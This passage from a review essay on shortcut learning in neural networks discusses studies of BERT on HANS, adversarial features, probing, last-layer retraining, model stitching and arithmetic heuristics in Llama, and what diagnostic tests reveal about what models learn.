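where *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest description of the rule, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *a* is 1, making the description ten bits longer lowers this limit by a factor of about a thousand.

Training does not choose weights at random, so the formula alone can't explain what networks learn. Scimeca and colleagues took networks that already used a particular cue, disturbed their weights and retrained the networks on the pictures where all the cues agreed. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large disturbances. Those that had used shape, size or orientation increasingly switched to colour as the disturbances grew.

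In a similar test on photographs of faces, networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. A network meant to estimate age could therefore judge ethnicity instead if the two were correlated in its training set. The bias was weaker than the one towards colour, and none of the three cues fully explained the networks' accuracy, so they must have used other cues too.

As with the stars and moons, nothing in these drawings made shape the intended answer. The study did not test people, many of whom might also sort red squares and green ellipses by colour.

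### A hundred versions of BERT

Scimeca and colleagues trained each network ten times and got much the same order of preference. In other cases, the training data do less to determine which rule a network learns. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT, and only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT varied.

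On ordinary MNLI pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On HANS, their accuracy on the non-entailed pairs for the lexical overlap rule varied enormously:

| Construction | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
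| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The original HANS study reported 0% accuracy for BERT on examples with swapped subjects and objects. That was evidently an unlucky run, and from another run researchers might have concluded that BERT handles word order fairly well.

McCoy and colleagues think that training can reach many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well, so which one it reaches is essentially arbitrary. This is plausible, but the outcomes were not evenly spread between the shortcut and the intended solution. The best run scored 55% across all five constructions, barely above guessing, and every run failed on passives. Training consistently pushed BERT away from making full use of sentence structure, by an amount that varied randomly between runs.

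Easy cues may lead to more consistent results than hard ones. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, networks that learned an easy cue represented their inputs in much the same way from run to run, while those that learned a hard cue varied more. This could explain why networks relied on colour so consistently, while BERT's partial grasp of word order varied between runs.

The general name for this problem is underspecification. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits D'Amour and colleagues with showing in 2022 that it is widespread in machine learning, and that models which do equally well in training can behave differently in use.

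### Do scale and pretraining help?

In the artificial experiments, making networks larger did not remove the preference for easy cues. Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks had a stronger shortcut bias, and larger networks still ignored the vehicles in Shah and colleagues' pictures. Larger language models do score better on HANS, but they have usually also been trained on more text, so the improvement may not come from size itself.

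Pretraining could help by making the intended cue easier to extract. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already learned part of a complex rule, so it needs fewer examples before the rule is worth using, but they did not test this. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), a study of where shortcuts arise inside vision networks, concludes that early layers trained on data without the shortcut make a network more robust, because the final layers then have to use the core cue.

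But pretraining on ordinary data does not guarantee that a network will use the intended cue. Hermann and colleagues found the same sensitivity to backgrounds in networks pretrained on ImageNet, and all 100 versions of BERT were pretrained too. Whether pretraining made the intended cue easy to use probably matters more than whether the network was pretrained at all.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

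In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) question the standard used so far, which judges a solution by what people would do. An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these errors come from features that people can't see but that do predict the label, rather than from flaws in the network, as many researchers had thought.

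They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0

A useful feature is robust if its correlation with the correct label stays positive on average even after an opponent makes the most damaging small change allowed to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but does not meet this condition. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, so it does not favor ears or a tail over any other feature that predicts equally well.

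"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment with training pictures that look mislabelled to a person. The researchers took a photograph, for example of a dog, and chose another class at random, such as "cat". They changed the photograph very slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". A new network trained only on these altered pictures still did well on unaltered photographs with correct labels, so it must have learned something from the tiny changes that also helps to identify real cats.

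In a second version, each class had one fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. A network that learned from what people see would then call real dogs cats. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that networks could learn the invisible features even in this version, where the visible ones indicated a different class.

Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, building a training set that mostly kept the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a network that resisted small changes fairly well, so the vulnerability is partly a property of the data.

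Not every adversarial example works this way. Some exploit blind spots in one network, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and questions whether the non-robust features are really useful, because the experimenters extracted them from networks trained on labelled pictures.

The experiment does not show whether the invisible features reflect something about cats or only something about how this set of cat pictures was put together. The new network did well on an ordinary test set, but so did the classifier that recognised horses by the copyright tag on their pictures.

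The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that the unexpected features networks use might be real knowledge that people lack, or artefacts of the way networks process their input. Even an artefact can be informative. For example, a camera produces lens flare, but someone who understands how this happens can use the flare to work out where the sun was. On this view, judging whether a feature is trustworthy requires knowing why it predicts the label, as well as how accurately it does so.

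People trust plenty of methods without knowing why they work, which is reasonable as long as conditions stay the same. The chest X-ray networks could rely on signs of which hospital an image came from only while hospitals differed in how common pneumonia was. Nobody could have predicted when the networks would fail without knowing that they used those signs.

### How people predict where a model will succeed

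A solution can also be unexpected because people misjudge how well one right answer predicts the next. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

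For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. To find pairs where they did, the researchers trained BERT to predict people's revisions and used its predictions to choose later questions. BERT predicted that people were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

People sometimes revised their expectations of a model in ways that seemed sensible but were wrong. One question described soccer players trading positions and asked where one of them ended up. People who saw Llama-2 70B answer it correctly became more confident that the model would get an almost identical question right, but it didn't. The model also answered a question about economic quantities correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic, which a person who could answer the first question would almost certainly manage.

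Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's confidence matched eight models' results. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is a person's confidence from 0 to 1, the score for a question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

before rescaling to run from 0 to 1. A larger *α* puts more weight on the model's mistakes. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when confidence exceeds *α*/(1 + *α*), so *α* = 1 means a threshold of 50% and *α* = 99 a threshold of 99%.

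| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best at the lower threshold but came last at the higher one. Vafa and colleagues attribute the last-place result to false confidence, in which people see a capable model answer one question well and then trust it too much on others.

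The evidence for this reversal is thin. At a 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and the figures imply that average confidence on those questions was about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. The confidence figures are also BERT's estimates of what people would think, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The evidence for individual failures is more convincing because it compares real people's revised estimates with a model's answers. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and people who have used language models for longer may have learned to expect such gaps.

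## Does failing a diagnostic test show what a model has learned inside?

Researchers can infer too much from a diagnostic score, just as the participants in Vafa and colleagues' study inferred too much about a model from a single answer. In the first HANS study, BERT scored 0% on pairs like "The actor thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the actor". That score could support a claim about behaviour (BERT answers as if it followed the rule "shared words mean entailment"), about mechanism (BERT's calculations actually carry out that rule), or about knowledge (BERT can't tell who thanked whom).

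McCoy and colleagues claimed only that BERT's answers were consistent with the heuristics. They doubted that the answers showed what BERT knew, because the same version of BERT had done well on tests of grammar.

### Does BERT know which noun is the subject?

Those tests come from Goldberg (2019), *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*. In "The judges near the actor know the lawyer", the verb "know" agrees with "judges", although "actor" is closer. Goldberg hid the verb in sentences like this and compared the scores BERT gave to the singular and plural forms. BERT had no extra training for the task. On Wikipedia sentences with one to four distracting nouns between subject and verb, it scored the correct form higher 96–97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

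BERT was trained on Wikipedia, and the meaning of a sentence can also reveal the correct verb. So Goldberg also tested it on nonsense sentences, made by replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with random words of the same grammatical kind. Accuracy fell to 83%, still far above guessing.

*Does BERT really agree?* (Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau, 2022) reports a less favourable result. On its nonsense sentences, BERT did well with simple patterns but failed when there was even one distracting noun. Goldberg's figure for nonsense sentences with one such noun was 81%, but it comes from only 63 sentence pairs. BERT's grasp of subjects seems real but partly dependent on familiar combinations of words.

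Agreement tests check whether a model can find the noun that a verb agrees with, which is not the same as working out who did what to whom. Training on MNLI might also have damaged whatever BERT knew beforehand.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested more directly whether BERT lacks the relevant grammar. If it does, it should need many new examples of each construction. If it has the grammar but training on MNLI didn't require it, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and the improvement should spread to others.

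They took sentences from MNLI and swapped subject and object. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", for instance, does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Adding 405 such pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, raised BERT's accuracy on the swapped pairs in HANS to 100%. With 101 pairs it reached only 53%. Other constructions also improved, although none of the added pairs contained them:

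| HANS pairs where the right answer is "not entailed" | MNLI only | MNLI plus swapped sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 100% |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" | 41% | 89% |
| Relative clause | 33% | 83% |
| "The managers heard the secretary resigned" → "The managers heard the secretary" | 2% | 50% |
| Passive | 1% | 13% |

Some of this improvement probably comes from a greater tendency to answer "not entailed", since accuracy on the entailed pairs fell. But that tendency should also have raised accuracy on passives, which barely improved. Adding the sentences with shuffled words and random labels did not help. So for most of these constructions, BERT already represented much of the information it needed but had not used it for inference. Min and colleagues accept that passives may be an exception, which BERT might have to learn almost from scratch.

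### Reading shape out of a network that answers by texture

Researchers often look for information that a network contains but doesn't use by freezing the network and training a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal activations. Hermann and colleagues did this with an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on centre crops of ImageNet pictures. When a picture's shape and texture conflicted, ResNet-50's own answers matched the shape only 16% of the time. A probe on its last convolutional layer identified the shape 66% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

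The contrast is more striking in AlexNet, whose answers matched the shape 19% of the time and the texture 32%, while probes on its convolutional layers identified the shape more accurately (78%) than the texture (66%). In both networks, probes on later layers identified shape less accurately. Unlike the networks, the probes had the advantage of training on conflict pictures, but they could not have scored so well if the networks had discarded information about shape early on.

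Naming the category of a shape is easier than tracing its outline. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, therefore trained probes to mark which pixels of a photograph belong to an object. They scored the overlap between the marked and the true regions, with 100 for a perfect match. For comparison, they also tried a network with random weights and one that they trained from end to end on the outlining task:

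| ResNet-50 | Probe with one layer | Probe with three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, then frozen | 70.6 | 79.8 |
| Trained on the outlining task | 80.2 | 82.2 |

A three-layer probe on the ImageNet network closed 90% of the gap in score between the random network and the one trained for the task, while a one-layer probe closed 70%. A larger probe can learn more of the task itself, so its score is weaker evidence of what the network had already learned.

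Replacing the textures in the test photographs lowered the ImageNet network's score to 45.7, while a network trained on stylized pictures scored 60.3. Islam and colleagues also ranked the ImageNet network's units by how consistently they responded to the same shape or the same texture. A probe using only the top texture units traced outlines better than one using only the top shape units. The network may largely have represented where the fur stops, which gives a cat's outline in an ordinary photograph but not in one whose textures have been replaced.

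### Replacing the last layer

A probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network could use it for its task. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether it could. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small set in which birds and backgrounds were balanced. The last layer of an image classifier takes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers calculate. The earlier layers stayed frozen, so the new last layer could change the weights of existing features but not create new features.

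Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. In the same comparison, Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training of the whole network reached 91.4% on the worst group. The network must therefore have already contained the features for recognising the birds.

A second experiment supports this. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on four versions of Waterbirds and tested each one with the usual backgrounds and with plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

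| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land, yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the other networks did. It relied on the background first but could use the bird itself when the background didn't help.

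The last row shows that the same low score on the diagnostic test can have quite different causes. That network trained on birds against grey, so its training pictures could not have taught it which background goes with which bird. Yet on pictures with backgrounds, it scored about the same as the network trained on the usual Waterbirds mixture. Unfamiliar scenery may have confused it, or it may have kept some link between water and waterbirds from ImageNet, on which all four networks were pretrained.

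Pretraining on ImageNet also makes the main result less surprising, because the networks had already been trained on many kinds of birds. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on joined pictures like Shah and colleagues', with an easy digit in one half and something harder in the other. A network could score 0% on its worst group when the harder half showed a coat or a dress, yet still contain enough information for a new last layer to do well. A new last layer could recover much less when the harder half showed a car or a truck and the digit predicted the label perfectly. In that case, failing the test comes closer to showing that the network lacks the knowledge.

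Last-layer retraining did less to reduce texture bias. Retraining ResNet-50's last layer on stylized pictures raised its shape bias from 21% to 34%, whereas training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the group where a model does worst but leaves the model susceptible to spurious cues.

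### Where do the BERTs part ways?

These results don't show whether a model that behaves as if it used word overlap actually computes it. The hundred versions of BERT are useful for studying this question because they scored about the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared them by mixing their weights. If *A* and *B* are the lists of weights of two models, every mixture

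*αA* + (1 − *α*)*B*, with *α* between 0 and 1

is also a model, and its loss on MNLI can be measured. If the loss stays low all the way from *A* to *B*, the two models lie in the same basin, like two points on the floor of one valley. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the largest value, over all *α*, of

loss of the mixture − [*α* × loss of *A* + (1 − *α*) × loss of *B*]

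Juneja and colleagues took the five models that did best on the lexical overlap part of HANS and the five that did worst. When they interpolated between the weights of two models, the loss stayed low if both came from the same group, but usually rose to a barrier if they came from different groups. They then sorted the models into two clusters by the size of these barriers, measured only on ordinary MNLI examples, and a model's cluster predicted its accuracy on HANS.

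So models from good and bad runs differ in more than how readily they predict "entailed". The models that did well on lexical overlap tended to do worse on the constituent rule. They seem to have taken account of phrases and then accepted any complete phrase from the premise. The models in the smaller cluster behaved more as if each sentence were an unordered set of words. Both kinds of model used heuristics, so "shortcut" and "intended solution" would be the wrong labels for the clusters. A researcher who tested only lexical overlap would have mistaken the phrase heuristic for understanding.

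Juneja and colleagues followed the models through training on a related task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Models near the border between clusters sometimes moved to the better one. Those in the middle of the worse cluster became more separated from the rest, so longer training would probably not have helped them.

Barriers show that two models differ, but not where. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) located the difference by stitching models together. A sentence pair went through the early layers of one BERT, and the result was passed to the later layers of another. The study used the ten best and ten worst models on lexical overlap, which made 190 pairs of models.

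Stitching two models together at an early layer hardly affected accuracy on MNLI, whether or not they came from the same group. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model, stitching models from different groups lowered accuracy significantly, while stitching models from the same group still had almost no effect. BERT has 12 layers, so the two groups seem to process sentences in much the same way until roughly the last three.

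Brown and colleagues conclude that all the models build generally useful features and only "decide" near the end whether to use the overlap heuristic. The evidence that the models differ near the end is strong, but the claim that this difference concerns the overlap heuristic still depends on the HANS results. Stitching shows that one model's late features don't work well with another model's final layers, but it doesn't show which rule those features serve.

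### Arithmetic by many small rules

Identifying the rule itself requires examining single units more closely. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this for four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A model might have learned a procedure that works for numbers of any size, as children do, or it might have memorised the answers.

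The researchers began by finding the parts of the model that matter. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced the output of one component with the output it had given for another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the right answer became less likely, the component mattered. These components accounted for 96% of the model's performance, by a measure based on its score for the right answer. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

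Many of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One activated when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. No such rule can solve the problem alone, but each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they usually give it the highest score. In an invented example, one rule favors numbers between 150 and 180 and another favors numbers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both, and a third rule could pick one of them.

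A program matched 91% of the important neurons to types of rule that Nikankin and colleagues had defined. To test whether these rules affected the model's answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on problems that did not fit. Other rules still favoured the right answer, which partly explains why accuracy didn't fall further.

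They call this a "bag of heuristics", halfway between a procedure and memorisation. Switching these neurons off changes the answers, which is strong evidence that they contribute to them. Whether they amount to a poor substitute for an algorithm is partly a matter of definition, since enough rules about ranges and remainders could in principle determine any answer exactly, though in practice Llama's did not. On problems that Llama got wrong, plenty of neurons matched, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker than on problems it got right.

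The rule types also depend on what people could recognise in the neurons' activity, as the paper acknowledges. These models process a number such as 226 as one unit, so they could not easily have used a digit-by-digit method. A model that processes single digits, or writes out its working, might use a different method.

Results from diagnostic datasets are hard to interpret when dozens of rules each contribute a little to a model's answers. A cue conflict assumes a small number of candidate rules that give different answers. Here, the model may follow the suspected rule on some items and not on others, and no percentage would describe a single rule it uses.

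### Finding a shortcut and taking it out

If a shortcut has a specific location inside a model, researchers should be able to remove it there, but they must first find it. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts (2025)*, which investigates shortcuts inside text classifiers, warns that attention scores alone can be misleading because redundant information can bias them.

UNMASK, by Ravuru and Srivastava, looks for the shortcut by examining the classifier's outputs. Before editing a pattern out of sentences, the researchers screen it on real examples where the pattern points to the wrong label. A classifier that relies on the pattern should give that wrong label unusually often.

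These checks matter because a model may not rely on a strong correlation in the data. In MNLI, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis raises the odds of a contradiction about tenfold, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern. The researchers also ran the procedure on film reviews, where words like "wonderful" predict the label because they are part of what the task measures. As they had hoped, none of the 13 patterns they could test counted as a shortcut, but they used only a single run of one model.

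They then tried several ways of removing the confirmed shortcuts. One method, LEACE, erases the directions in a model's internal numbers that carry information about a pattern. It lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points and was ineffective against the heuristics. The lower accuracy is not very surprising, since shared words are legitimate evidence in many sentence pairs and the model could no longer use them.

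Last-layer retraining did no better on natural language inference, where it lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points without a gain on HANS to make up for it. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer cannot reweight grammatical patterns spread across three labels. The stitching results suggest another possible reason. If the BERTs diverge several layers before the end, replacing only the last layer leaves the earlier differences in place.

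The same method worked well for detecting toxic comments, where the shortcut is often a single word that names a religious or ethnic group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% using groups labelled by hand, whereas UNMASK formed its groups from the patterns it found.

UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can check, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or style. Because it edits the input, it can show that a model depends on a cue, but not which part of the model is responsible.

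### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence (what someone knows or can do) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion). Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines must make the same distinction. A network that fails on silhouettes may still represent shape, just as a person who fails a spelling test in a noisy room may still be able to spell.

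In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) use one case study to show how a human point of view can distort the interpretation of a machine's results. Another case study distinguishes mechanisms that are sufficient for a visual reasoning task from those that are necessary. Earlier work had suggested that such a task requires feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, but Funke and colleagues found that it might not.

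Some recent models have done better or worse on a test depending on how the task was presented. Changing the prompt was enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to get the car wash question right most of the time, and o3 did as well as people on ConceptARC only when given the puzzles as text.

However, this distinction can be used to excuse any failure, because the prompt might have been wrong. A helpful prompt may also supply the knowledge being tested. Claims of hidden competence therefore need their own controls. Min and colleagues had one, because the benefit of their swapped sentences spread to constructions that those sentences did not contain. Islam and colleagues' network with random weights served a similar purpose.

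One can also reply to Firestone that, in practice, people who use a system depend on its performance. Features of the lungs that a hospital classifier's last layer ignores don't help any patient. That reply seems right for deciding whether to use the classifier today, but competence matters a great deal for deciding how to repair it. The Waterbirds network needed a new last layer and a small, balanced set of pictures, while fixing BERT's trouble with passives would probably take far more training examples.

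### What tests and internal analysis can each supply

Internal analysis would be hard to interpret without behavioural tests. The barriers between the hundred BERTs divide the models into two groups by their weights, but researchers needed HANS to show that the groups treat word order differently. Brown and colleagues also needed HANS to choose which models to stitch. A behavioural test can also measure how often a shortcut causes errors, whereas a probe that reads shape from a layer with 66% accuracy doesn't measure how often the network will misname a cat.

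Looking inside a model helps most when different methods produce the same behaviour. Llama's correct answers to subtraction problems match a calculator's, and only the experiments on its neurons revealed how differently it had reached them. Internal analysis can also give earlier warning. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the connections between models early in training may predict which heuristics the models will end up with, before anyone has written a test for those heuristics.

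Anyone can test a commercial model on HANS, but mixing weights, stitching layers and switching off neurons all require access to its weights. The largest model in these internal studies is Llama 3 70B, from 2024, and most of the others are versions of BERT or ResNet-50. Brown and colleagues caution that larger models have qualitatively different features, so their method may not carry over.
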